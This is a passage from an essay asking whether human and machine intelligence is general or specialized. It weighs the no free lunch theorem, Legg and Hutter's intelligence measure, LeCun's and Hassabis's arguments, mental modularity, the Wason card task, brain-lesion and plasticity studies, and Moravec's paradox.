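However, people chose to collect these datasets, usually because they expected to find a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the problems people work on share a kind of structure, not that the world as a whole does. This is enough to answer the argument from the theorem, which requires problems without structure, but a critic could still suspect that people collect the datasets that suit them.

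Goldblum and colleagues also found that language models favor simple patterns. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. For example, n × (n + 2) gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when n counts up from zero. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became more complicated, and larger versions of the model favored simple sequences more strongly. Training on human text may not be the only source of this bias, because untrained GPT-2 models with random settings also generated simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones. Wolpert's theorem implies that an untrained network's accuracy at completing ten-bit sequences must average exactly 50% across all possible sequences, but the network can do better than chance on simple ones.

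Goldblum and colleagues use a calculation to challenge the common view that the theorem means each problem needs its own specially designed learner. Suppose a system contains 100 million learning methods and, for each new problem, picks the one that does best on 20,000 test examples. With more than 99% probability, that method's error on further examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test, so its score is unlikely to be mostly luck, even with so many candidates. The number of examples needed to choose safely grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Running 100 million methods would be impractical, as they acknowledge, but a system made entirely of specialists could in principle cover a very wide range of problems if it had a good way of choosing among them.

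They conclude that the theorem should play no part in discussions of which assumptions to build into a learner. This goes further than their evidence supports, since the theorem still correctly shows that some assumption is necessary. But it is fair to reject the theorem as proof that a mind must be narrow.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter put a preference for simplicity into their definition of intelligence. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and the total available in any environment is at most 1. Its universal intelligence is

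Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting with a typical intelligence-test question. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A five-term polynomial also produces those four numbers, but continues with 58. People reject it because it is more complicated, and Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should generally do the same.

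The weighting would give a specialist like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a very low score. If the shortest program for chess had 1,000 bits, for example, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1,000) to the total, a negligible amount, and Deep Blue would score little elsewhere because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and how much reward followed. This learner usually repeats whatever has worked best so far, and tries something at random one time in ten. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would outscore Deep Blue because it would pick up simple regularities in a great many environments.

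Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score on their measure. They call the human brain "quite specialised", because much of it handles information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score higher. No one can settle this by calculation, because the measure depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly.

Critics objected that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem requires every environment to have equal weight, which isn't the case in their formula. They accepted that someone might prove a different theorem limiting how well any computable agent can score, but in 2007 they knew of none. Goldfeder and colleagues still cite the no free lunch theorem against definitions of this type. They add that a system with finite energy that tried to cover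 infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This would be true if every task counted equally and nothing learned from one helped with another. But the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of simple environments account for nearly all of the score, and a system could concentrate on those. Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that no real machine can reach the maximum score is better supported, and Legg and Hutter accept it.

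A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as simple. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter point out that translating a program into another language adds only a fixed number of bits, whatever the program, and they expect that number to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a hundred extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10^30. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), citing work by Leike and Hutter, describes the choice of language as "highly nontrivial". Someone could design a language in which one short word stood for chess, and Deep Blue would then score well. A language with short words for faces, tools and paths through a forest would make people look more general than a language based on arithmetic would. The formula avoids the theorem's assumption that all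 problems count equally, but whoever uses it still has to decide which problems count most.

### LeCun's count

LeCun's remark on the Lex Fridman Podcast about how little the visual cortex can compute came from a counting argument. He gave a fuller version of the argument on X in December 2025, in reply to Hassabis. For simplicity, he treats each of the roughly one million fibers in the optic nerve as either on or off. A yes-or-no question about what the eye sees, such as whether a cat is in view, is then a rule that assigns yes or no to every pattern of a million bits.

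This is the lamp puzzle with a million switches. Three switches have 2^3 = 8 positions and 2^8 = 256 wirings. A million fibers have 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to assign yes or no to each pattern. To estimate how many of these functions a brain could represent, LeCun supposes that it has 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. The brain then holds at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so it can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different states. Even if it computed a different function in every state, it could represent only a minuscule fraction of the possible functions.

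The arithmetic is correct, but it would give the same result for any other physical system. A computer that could store 10^80 bits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, could represent at most 2^(10^80) functions. Covering all the possible functions would take about 10^301,030 bits, so by this standard even that computer would be extremely specialized.

The count is no better for comparing minds. An octopus has far fewer neurons than a person, so it could presumably represent a smaller share of all possible functions, but both shares are practically zero and differ only because of storage. LeCun's limit for the brain is 400 terabytes. A computer with thirty large hard drives that only looked up answers in an enormous random table could represent more functions than a brain with that limit, yet nobody would call the computer more general than a person or an octopus.

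Most of the functions in the count also differ from one another only in their answers to patterns that no eye will ever receive. Someone who took in ten new patterns every second for eighty years, without sleeping, would see about 25 billion of them. Storing an arbitrary yes or no for each would take 25 billion bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the storage LeCun allows. Lack of storage therefore doesn't rule out any function on the patterns a person sees in a lifetime. A person still couldn't learn all those functions, since a random list of 25 billion answers would be impossible to memorize and wouldn't help with the next pattern. But the obstacle there is that the answers follow no rule, and a larger brain would have the same problem.

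There are better examples of human limits than the ones the count provides. A very short program can tell whether the number of active fibers is odd or even, but no one could tell just by looking. To show that human intelligence is narrow in a way that matters, LeCun would need many examples of simple rules like this that people can't see, preferably including some useful ones.

### The scrambled optic nerve

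LeCun's thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve, which he called "quasi-mathematical" on the Lex Fridman Podcast, gives a more informative kind of limit. In it, someone reconnects the nerve's fibers in random order. The scrambled signal still contains everything the original did. Describing how to put a million fibers back in order would take about 18 million bits, a little over two megabytes, which the brain could easily store. The signal also contains the information needed to find that order. Neighboring points in a scene tend to be similarly bright, so a computer program could work out which fibers belong next to each other by recording which ones tend to be active together. If LeCun is right that a person would never learn to see properly with such a nerve, it is because the wiring of the visual cortex is too fixed to use these correlations.

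It matters a great deal whether a brain's specialization is fixed or can change with experience. Yudkowsky discusses this in the MIRI reply, in connection with Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the predictor that always says 73%, which can't learn anything else. Or it might be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This predictor also starts at 73%, but it can learn. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, its prediction would have fallen to about 13%, and it would keep falling. Yudkowsky regards it as an empirical question which of the two the brain resembles.

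Goldblum and colleagues ran a test on artificial networks that is similar to LeCun's thought experiment. LeCun had compared the wiring of the visual cortex to a convolutional network, an image-processing network whose units each take input from a small patch of neighboring pixels. Goldblum and colleagues gave such networks data unrelated to images, including records of airline delays and clicks on web pages. They turned each record into a small picture in which each pixel represented one item of information and the arrangement of the pixels had no meaning. The networks performed well even though their strong built-in assumption that neighboring pixels are related did not fit the data. Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this success to a general preference for simple solutions.

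That result shows that a learner with parts built for one purpose can be useful for another, and that the assumptions we notice in its design may not be the ones that determine how broadly it can learn. It doesn't refute LeCun, because he predicted only that scrambled vision would never be as good as normal vision, and because predicting airline delays from a table is much easier than seeing. The thought experiment can't replace evidence from people, and the nearest such evidence would come from those who have had to adapt to unusual sensory input.

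### Unlimited pen and paper

In his reply to LeCun, reported by The Decoder, Hassabis argued that the brain is general "in the Turing Machine sense". In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He modeled it on a clerk calculating with pencil and paper. He also showed that one such machine, now known as a universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other when that machine's rules are written on its tape. A system with this ability is called Turing complete. Hassabis based his claim about what brains can learn on the view that they, like large AI models, are approximate Turing machines.

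LeCun conceded part of this in his December 2025 post. He agreed that a properly trained person with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, but said that such a person would be horribly inefficient for most problems. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, call it far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing complete. The supply of paper matters to both sides because without it a brain has only its own limited memory. Language models have a similar limit. Goldblum and colleagues note that standard models are not Turing complete even when they write out their reasoning, since they can consider only a certain amount of text at a time.

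Chess shows how large the gap between principle and practice can be. A person could in principle play as well as the best chess engine by carrying out its program by hand. But if choosing a move takes a billion steps, and the person does one step every second without stopping, the move will take about 32 years. According to The Decoder, LeCun similarly says that people are bad at chess because they are too slow to explore the tree of possible moves and can't remember enough of it.

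A system can also be Turing complete without being able to learn. A home computer from 1985 would be Turing complete if someone kept supplying it with disks, but it could do only what its programmers told it to. The clerk with the pencil can likewise follow any set of rules that someone gives her, but a person who learns something new often has to find the rules herself. Hassabis said that brains could learn anything computable, not just compute it, and the theory of Turing machines doesn't support that stronger claim without further argument. Turing completeness is too weak a test of generality, since an old home computer would pass it. LeCun's count has the opposite fault, because even a mind the size of the universe would be specialized by that standard.

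The reply about finite time and memory is therefore correct, but how much it matters depends on the problem. Adding up all the whole numbers from one to a billion, at one number per second, would take 32 years, as long as the chess move. But anyone who knows that the sum can be found by multiplying a billion by a billion and one, then dividing by two, can work it out in a few minutes. People get around the slowness of their brains by finding such shortcuts and by building machines to do the steps for which no shortcut is known, though neither method works for every problem. How general people are in practice depends on how often shortcuts exist and how good people are at finding them.

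### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, thinks that this ability to find explanations has no limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone or anything could understand. He argues that only a lack of speed or memory could put an explanation beyond us, because the brain is a universal computer and can therefore carry out any kind of thinking that another computer can. People can overcome a lack of speed or memory with tools, as they have done since they invented writing. Deutsch compares the belief in things forever beyond human understanding to a belief in the supernatural. By the same reasoning, he expects that an AI might think faster than people and remember more, but would not have a type of understanding that is closed to them.

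If he is right, LeCun's comparison with all possible functions is irrelevant. Nearly all of those functions are random lists of answers with no explanation to find, so a universal explainer would not need to learn them.

But Deutsch's view goes further than the theory of computation. The person who works through the chess engine's program for 32 years will complete the computation and get an excellent move, but she may have no explanation of why it is good. An explanation might be a million pages long, and she might be unable to take it in even if a library stored it for her. Deutsch could answer that she might find a shorter explanation or enlarge her memory with technology. However, it is hard to know in advance whether a shorter one exists, and if most of the relevant memory is in a machine, it is less clear that she is the one who understands.

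Deutsch's claim is also about what people could do given unlimited time. If physicists fail to explain something for a century, he can say they haven't found the explanation yet. So his view is compatible with people being slow and unreliable at most kinds of problem, which is much of what LeCun means by specialized.

Deutsch and his opponents may also have different abilities in mind. As Chollet says, a human driver couldn't navigate a city with a four-dimensional street plan. But mathematicians have understood four-dimensional geometry since the nineteenth century, and one of them could calculate the shortest route with pencil and paper. Deutsch would count that as understanding the city, but Chollet would point out that the mathematician still couldn't drive through it.

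## Is the human mind a set of separate modules?

One version of the claim that human intelligence is specialized is that the mind is a collection of devices, each built for one problem that human ancestors faced. If so, people might be helpless with any problem that had no device of its own. Evidence about people can count for or against this version, which was not true of LeCun's count of possible functions. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about whether such devices exist, how many there are, and how separate they are.

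### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates what he meant by a module. Two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads that point outward and the other has arrowheads that point inward. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, because the part of the mind that judges length by eye can't use that knowledge. Fodor called this property informational encapsulation, and he thought it mattered more than any other in deciding whether a system is a module.

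The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists eight other features that Fodor expected modules to have. They deal with one kind of input, start automatically, finish within about half a second, and produce fairly simple results. Their intermediate steps stay hidden from consciousness. They use fixed brain circuits, develop on a regular schedule, and break down in characteristic ways. Fodor didn't require a module to have all nine features, only most of them to a fair degree. He thought understanding speech was a good candidate. People who know English can't hear it as mere noise, even if they try, and they can repeat what a speaker is saying only a quarter of a second behind.

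Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning was not. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might matter. A woman who wonders why newspapers are piling up on her neighbor's doorstep might think of his bad heart, the school holidays, or a remark he once made about Portugal. She will also consider how well each explanation fits with the rest of what she believes. A module couldn't do this, because it would be sealed off from most of what she knows. So in Fodor's account, the abilities people usually mean by general intelligence belong to the part of the mind that isn't modular. He was pessimistic about explaining that part, because he thought that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anyone understands it.

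Fodor's claim about perception and language has met with objections too. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people listened to sentences in which the first sound of a word was missing. They heard "-eel" as "wheel" when it was on the axle and as "peel" when it was on the orange, so knowledge of axles and oranges seems to affect what people hear. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies with upbringing. Hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are almost immune to it, while Western adults are more susceptible than adults elsewhere. This suggests that childhood experience helps to set up even a system that adults can't influence by thinking. Fodor's view can accommodate this if modules can develop differently in different surroundings, but they would then be less like devices that evolution supplies ready-made.

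### Modules for reasoning

Other researchers, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Steven Pinker and Dan Sperber, extended specialization to reasoning and decision-making. Philosophers call this view massive modularity. Its defenders argue that a learner with no specialized mechanisms would have too many possible actions to choose from. A person who can do any of 20 things each minute has about ten trillion possible plans for the next ten minutes (20^10), and most of them are useless or dangerous. In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) argued that only a narrow range of behavior helps an animal survive and reproduce, so an animal that had to find that behavior by general trial and error would lose out to rivals that already knew roughly where to look. A mechanism for choosing food, for example, can attend only to signs of nutritional value. Since human ancestors had to find food,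 choose mates and cooperate, natural selection would have given them a different mechanism for each task, as it gave them a heart and a liver.

The argument shows that a mind needs some way of ignoring most possibilities, but it is less convincing as an argument for many separate mechanisms. The visitor with the lamp and three switches also had to choose among hundreds of possible wirings, and the broad assumption that wirings tend to be simple alone made her predictions much better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further objections from the philosopher Richard Samuels. First, a system can have access to everything a person knows without searching all of it, just as someone can use a library without reading every book. Second, a few general mechanisms that draw on a store of specialized knowledge might solve problems as well as a large set of specialized mechanisms.

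People can also learn what to ignore. A strong chess player considers only a few of the moves open to her, and her knowledge of which ones to consider can't have come from natural selection. If she can learn to narrow down her options through practice, then people's ability to do the same when they choose food or friends doesn't show that they were born with a module for it.

### Four cards

The best-known evidence for modules in reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

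The answer is the A and the 8. The A might have a number other than 7 on its back, and the 8 might have an A. Either would break the rule. The 7 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 7. According to *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995), only about 10% of people get this right. Most choose the A and the 7, or only the A.

People do much better with a version about drinking. They are asked to imagine being a police officer enforcing a law that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card shows a person's drink on one side and age on the other, and the visible sides show a beer, a Coke, 16 years old and 22 years old. Most people correctly choose the beer and the 16-year-old, though the two puzzles seem to have the same logical form.

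Psychologists at first thought that the second version was easier because it was concrete and familiar. Cosmides pointed out that many other familiar topics made little difference. She counted 19 experiments with everyday rules about things like food, transport and school. Three produced a substantial improvement, two a weak one and 14 none. In all 16 experiments with rules like the drinking law, people improved substantially.

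She called these rules social contracts, because each requires anyone who takes a benefit to give something up or meet a requirement. They regulate social exchange, which Cosmides and Tooby (2015) define as providing a benefit on condition that the other person provides one in return. They give the example of Toma, a hunter-gatherer in the Kalahari in the 1960s. When he had eland fat to share, he noted who owned things he wanted and gave them especially generous portions. Evolutionary theorists had argued that such exchange can't evolve unless individuals can detect cheats, who take a benefit without giving one in return. Cosmides proposed that people have a specialized procedure that looks for cheats, and that in the drinking puzzle it happens to pick out the logically correct cards.

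To separate looking for cheats from reasoning logically, Cosmides turned the rule around. Suppose a father tells his children, "If you borrow the car, you must fill the tank." To catch a cheat, he should check the child who borrowed the car and the child who didn't fill the tank. Those are also the two he should check to test the rule logically. Now suppose he says, "If you fill the tank, you may borrow the car." A cheat is still someone who borrowed the car without filling the tank. But this rule, read literally, is broken only when a child fills the tank and doesn't get the car, so the logically correct choice is now the child who filled the tank and the one who didn't get the car. Cosmides predicted that people would look for cheats and so give the logically wrong answer, even with unfamiliar rules. She reports that all eight of her critical tests favored her theory over the two main alternatives.

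These experiments tested how adults reason but not where the procedure comes from. Children spend years being told what they must do before they can have what they want, and they might learn to watch for cheats from this. Cosmides thought the evidence as a whole made this unlikely, but these experiments alone do not rule it out.

Sperber and colleagues attribute the results to how people understand sentences. In their account, someone who hears the rule considers its implications in the order they come to mind, stops when she has found enough to make the rule worth stating, and chooses the cards that bear on those implications. "If there is an A, there is a 7" makes people think of cards with both an A and a 7, so they choose the A and the 7. A law against underage drinking makes them think of a 16-year-old with a beer, so they look for one.

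Sperber and colleagues also point to a version of the puzzle that has nothing to do with cheating. When the rule is "If there is an A on one side, there is not a 7 on the other," about 60% of people choose correctly. The rule makes them think of a card with an A and a 7, which is the card that would break it. Sperber and colleagues predicted that they could get most people to succeed on any topic if the exception came easily to mind. For example, a customer who has just complained of contaminated bottles hears the manager say that if a bottle comes from this factory, it is sterile. She should easily see that she needs to check the factory's bottles and the contaminated ones. Their own four experiments supported the prediction.

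Comparing the two standard versions may be misleading in any case, because people judge whether a rule is true in the letter puzzle, but take the law for granted and look for who is breaking it in the drinking puzzle. The 10% figure also makes people look worse at testing claims than they are, as a calculation by Sperber and colleagues shows. Suppose that the A and the 8 each have an even chance of breaking the rule. Someone who turns over only the A, a choice the experimenters mark as wrong, will still reach the right verdict three times out of four, because the verdict is wrong only if the A obeys the rule and the 8 breaks it.

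In 2000 Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied to Sperber and colleagues that the specialized procedure for social contracts takes over before general comprehension can determine people's choices. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) gave the same people descriptive rules and rules about duties, and concluded that how people understand a rule explains their choices in both cases. In *Use or misuse of the selection task*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) rejected the reply from Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby and called the puzzle's value for studying inference "grossly overestimated".

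Sperber himself defends massive modularity, and the 1995 paper leaves open whether the processes that understand sentences are specialized too. The dispute is therefore mostly about which mechanism people use on the puzzle, and either side could win it without showing whether people have a general ability to reason. The cheat detector that Cosmides proposed would also be quite broad. She contrasts it with what cleaner fish and the larger fish whose parasites they eat need. The cleaner only has to recognize its host and start eating, and the host only has to recognize the cleaner and not eat it. People exchange tools, food, information and favors, and keep finding new things to exchange, so she expected their procedure to work with anything they see as a cost or a benefit. It could therefore detect cheating on a software license as well as on a gift of fat.

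### What counts as a module

By 2006 the two sides were using "module" to mean different things. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) complained that critics kept treating massive modularity as the claim that the whole mind is made of Fodor's modules. They defined a module as a mechanism that evolution has specialized for some function, which didn't have to be fast, automatic or sealed off. They observed that a liver and a hair follicle are both specialized parts of the body but have so little in common that nobody would expect a single checklist to fit both. Pinker takes a similar view in remarks published in *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (JAC, 2020), where he calls "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers to talk about specialization.

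Barrett and Kurzban's definition avoids Fodor's argument about reasoning. They allow that a module might have access to information from across the mind but process only the kind it can use. For example, a mechanism that judges how often things happen might accept frequencies on any subject. They add that a mechanism can handle things it did not evolve to handle, if they arrive in a suitable form.

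Massive modularity rules out much less under the looser definition. Barrett and Kurzban say their question about function also applies to working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while using them. People use working memory to follow a recipe, add up a bill and understand a long sentence. If something so widely useful can be a module, then a mind made entirely of modules might be very general. An argument from this version of the theory that human intelligence is narrow would also need the claim that the modules have narrow uses.

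Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the debate confuses different ways of describing the mind, and that psychologists should stop using the word "modularity" on its own. They point out that vanilla ice cream can be correctly described by its taste or by its molecules, and that a drawing of the molecule isn't wrong because it leaves out the taste. They say Fodor was describing the mind as it seems to its owner, with a central "you" that knows and wants things and some processes outside its control. Evolutionary psychologists describe mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. At that level there is no central "you", because whatever produces the feeling of being in charge is itself a set of mechanisms. No mechanism has access to everything a person knows, so Pietraszewski and Wertz think it makes no sense to call some mechanisms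 sealed off and others not.

This explains why the two sides so often misunderstood each other, but Fodor's question remains. Even if no mechanism can use everything, some can use far more than others. The system that judges the length of a line can't use the reading on a ruler, while the woman puzzling over the newspapers can use a remark about Portugal. It is still an empirical question how much of their knowledge people can apply to a new problem, and whether they use some of the same mechanisms for very different problems. Neuroscientists have studied the second question directly.

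### Areas with their own jobs

After brain damage, some people can no longer recognize faces, see color or perceive motion, though their thinking is otherwise normal. Brain imaging has linked such abilities to particular areas. The best-known example is probably Nancy Kanwisher's work on the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects.

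It is less clear that any such area does only one job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports findings that the face area also becomes active when people look at cars and birds. Broca's area, which neurologists once thought only produced speech, is also involved in recognizing actions and imagining movements. The philosopher Michael Anderson cites many such findings to argue that most sizable areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contribute to several kinds of task.

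Brain maps can also make the divisions look sharper than they are. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, give the example of the visual cortex, where textbooks show neat stripes that respond to the left eye or the right. Most of the cells respond to both eyes to some extent. The borders look sharp because researchers color each point by the eye that produces the stronger response, even if the difference is slight. A map that shows one patch for faces and another for places might exaggerate in the same way, since an area can do much more for one kind of task than for others without being used only for that task.

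Language depends on fairly specialized brain areas, even though it seems to be involved in everything people do. A good deal of thinking can go on without these areas, although many people have thought that reasoning depends on language. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found that the language areas respond strongly when people read or hear sentences, and hardly at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still calculate and play chess.

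### A network for difficult tasks

Other brain areas, including parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and the insula, are active during nearly every kind of difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network. He thinks they break a task into steps, keep track of the goal and check that the person's actions serve it.

*Binet's Error* describes a test Duncan designed in which pairs of letters and digits flash up in quick succession. Participants must read out only the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and change sides when a certain signal appears. People with frontal lobe damage may understand these instructions and be able to repeat them afterward, yet fail to follow them. Duncan calls this goal neglect.

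Brain imaging can't show that the multiple-demand network is necessary, since an area might become active whenever people make an effort without helping them succeed. Brain injuries are better evidence. Researchers usually measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rather than acquired knowledge. In a common test, people choose which of several pieces completes a pattern. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* reports that Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found in 2010 that frontal injuries lower fluid intelligence, particularly when they include parts of the network. In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and a colleague compared damage to the network with damage to the language areas, and found that only damage to the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. This fits the imaging evidence that language and reasoning are separate.

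*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* supports part of this account with a larger study, and describes nearly all earlier work of this kind as small and inconclusive. It compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on a difficult version of the missing-piece test. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and those with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left. This confirms that an injury in one region can impair the ability to solve new problems while injuries elsewhere leave it largely intact. The multiple-demand network also includes parietal areas, but this result gives less support for their role.

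*A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a similar test. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored about half a standard deviation below healthy people on fluid intelligence and 1.3 standard deviations below them on a test of how many words they could produce. The gap in word production remained after the researchers allowed for the difference in fluid intelligence, so frontal damage affects something besides a single shared ability.

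Everyday competence may depend on still other parts of the brain. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, including Duncan, 2022) summarizes earlier findings on patients who took both standard laboratory tests and a task more like ordinary life. Loss of fluid intelligence, which was linked to damage in the network, predicted how badly patients did on several of the laboratory tests but not on the lifelike task. A patient might therefore solve abstract puzzles well and still be unable to complete a morning's errands.

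The evidence for a shared system is good, though the system's exact boundaries and functions are uncertain. This evidence is compatible with the evidence for specialized areas. Someone finding her way across a foreign city uses visual areas to recognize buildings and language areas to read the signs. She probably uses the multiple-demand network to keep her destination in mind and to plan a new route when a street is closed. Damage to the language areas might leave her unable to read the signs, while damage to the multiple-demand network might leave her able to read them but unable to stay on course.

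The shared system is active in tasks as different as remembering positions on a grid and doing arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can deal only with problems for which they have a dedicated device. But this doesn't prove that human intelligence is unlimited in its generality. The system is a piece of tissue with limited capacity, and by Barrett and Kurzban's definition it could count as a module whose function is to organize other modules.

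### Can an area change its job?

Areas of the adult brain could divide up the work because each was suited from the start to one kind of work, or because all of them started out much the same and specialized according to the signals they received. The second possibility would make the brain a more general learner. To test it, scientists have looked at what an area does when its usual signals never arrive.

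*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rewired the brains of newborn ferrets. They damaged one of the usual targets of the nerve fibers from the eye and cut the pathway that normally brings in sound. The fibers from the eye then grew into the relay station that serves the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light, and patches of cells responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as they do in the visual cortex. In a later study, ferrets with this rewiring on one side of the brain learned to give one response to a light and another to a sound. They could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on that side, but largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

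Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex was detecting the light, but they don't think it had become a visual cortex. Noticing a light is a very simple task that doesn't require the cells that prefer particular angles. The two areas also have a similar basic layout, and nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the signals had gone to the front of the brain. They quote the original researchers' suggestion that the primary sensory areas may all perform much the same operations on whatever signals they receive. That would be a kind of generality, though confined to areas that are already alike. The experiment doesn't test LeCun's prediction about the scrambled optic nerve, because the surgeons rerouted the fibers without scrambling them.

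In people who are blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Many scientists have concluded that the area takes on new functions when it receives no signals from the eyes, and *Compensatory plasticity* presents this view. In one experiment, blind people made twice as many mistakes reading Braille when magnetic pulses over the back of the head briefly disrupted the brain underneath.

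Makin and Krakauer argue that a brain area has changed its function only if it receives a new kind of input, processes it in a new way, and thereby affects behavior. They doubt that the visual cortex of blind people has changed in this way. The magnetic pulses disrupted Braille reading more when aimed at the visual cortex than at the area that processes touch from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex played only a supporting role. But later work showed that such pulses also interfere with understanding words, so the errors may have had nothing to do with touch. Most of the unusual activity is in higher visual areas, and many of these respond to touch or sound in sighted people too. When sighted people learn to read Braille by touch, they activate the area they normally use for printed words.

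The higher areas also seem to keep their original subject when they use a different sense. One area that responds to the sight of bodies and hands also responds more to the feel of a model hand than to the feel of other objects, both in blind people and in sighted people using touch. In cats deaf from birth, an area that normally locates sounds instead locates things at the edge of vision. These cats are better at this than hearing cats, but they lost the advantage when researchers temporarily switched off the area by cooling it. Cooling the same area in hearing cats did not affect their eyesight.

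Children who gain their sight late are further evidence that the visual cortex keeps its function. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. The children could immediately see something and were susceptible to illusions in which converging lines, like railroad tracks, make bars of equal length look unequal. This would be hard to explain if other senses had taken over their visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that some of the children may have been able to see a little before the operation.

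Part of the disagreement is about how much change counts as reorganization. In *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, people who were blind from birth learned to recognize shapes through a device that stimulates the tongue. They did about as well as blindfolded sighted people, and used the visual pathway that normally processes shape. The researchers took this as a sign both that the normal layout survives in blindness and that the visual cortex can reorganize itself to serve other senses. Makin and Krakauer would agree that the layout survives, but would describe the reorganization as the strengthening of existing connections. They insist that the dispute is about more than wording, because they deny that any part of the cortex can take up unrelated work, even in infancy.

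Makin and Krakauer's case is strong for the primary sensory areas and for the examples they examine, and it gives some support to LeCun's view that much of the brain's wiring is fixed. But the same examples show how little a fixed layout limits what people can learn. Blind people read Braille at an average of 7.5 characters a second, from dots about two millimeters apart. Some find their way around obstacles by listening to echoes. If Makin and Krakauer are right, blind people learn these skills with much the same cortical areas, doing much the same jobs, as in everyone else.

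## What does Moravec's paradox show about human abilities?

Much of the brain works on seeing, hearing and moving, which take people so little effort that they seldom think of them as intelligence. Engineers learned how difficult these abilities are when they tried to build machines that had them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, and "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues think it clearly shows that human generality is an illusion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who quotes Moravec's passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), doubts that the paradox is true.

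Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been finding their way around for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to starve or get eaten, so natural selection has steadily improved the abilities involved. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "a new trick" and thought it was hard only because our species had not yet mastered it, not because it was especially difficult in itself. He also held that it works only because a much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of the world supports it. Any calculator can work out a tip, while very few robots could catch a set of keys, yet a person doing both at once would probably say that the tip was the hard part.

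### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing it would take to match a person. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and engineers had already written programs that did a similar job.

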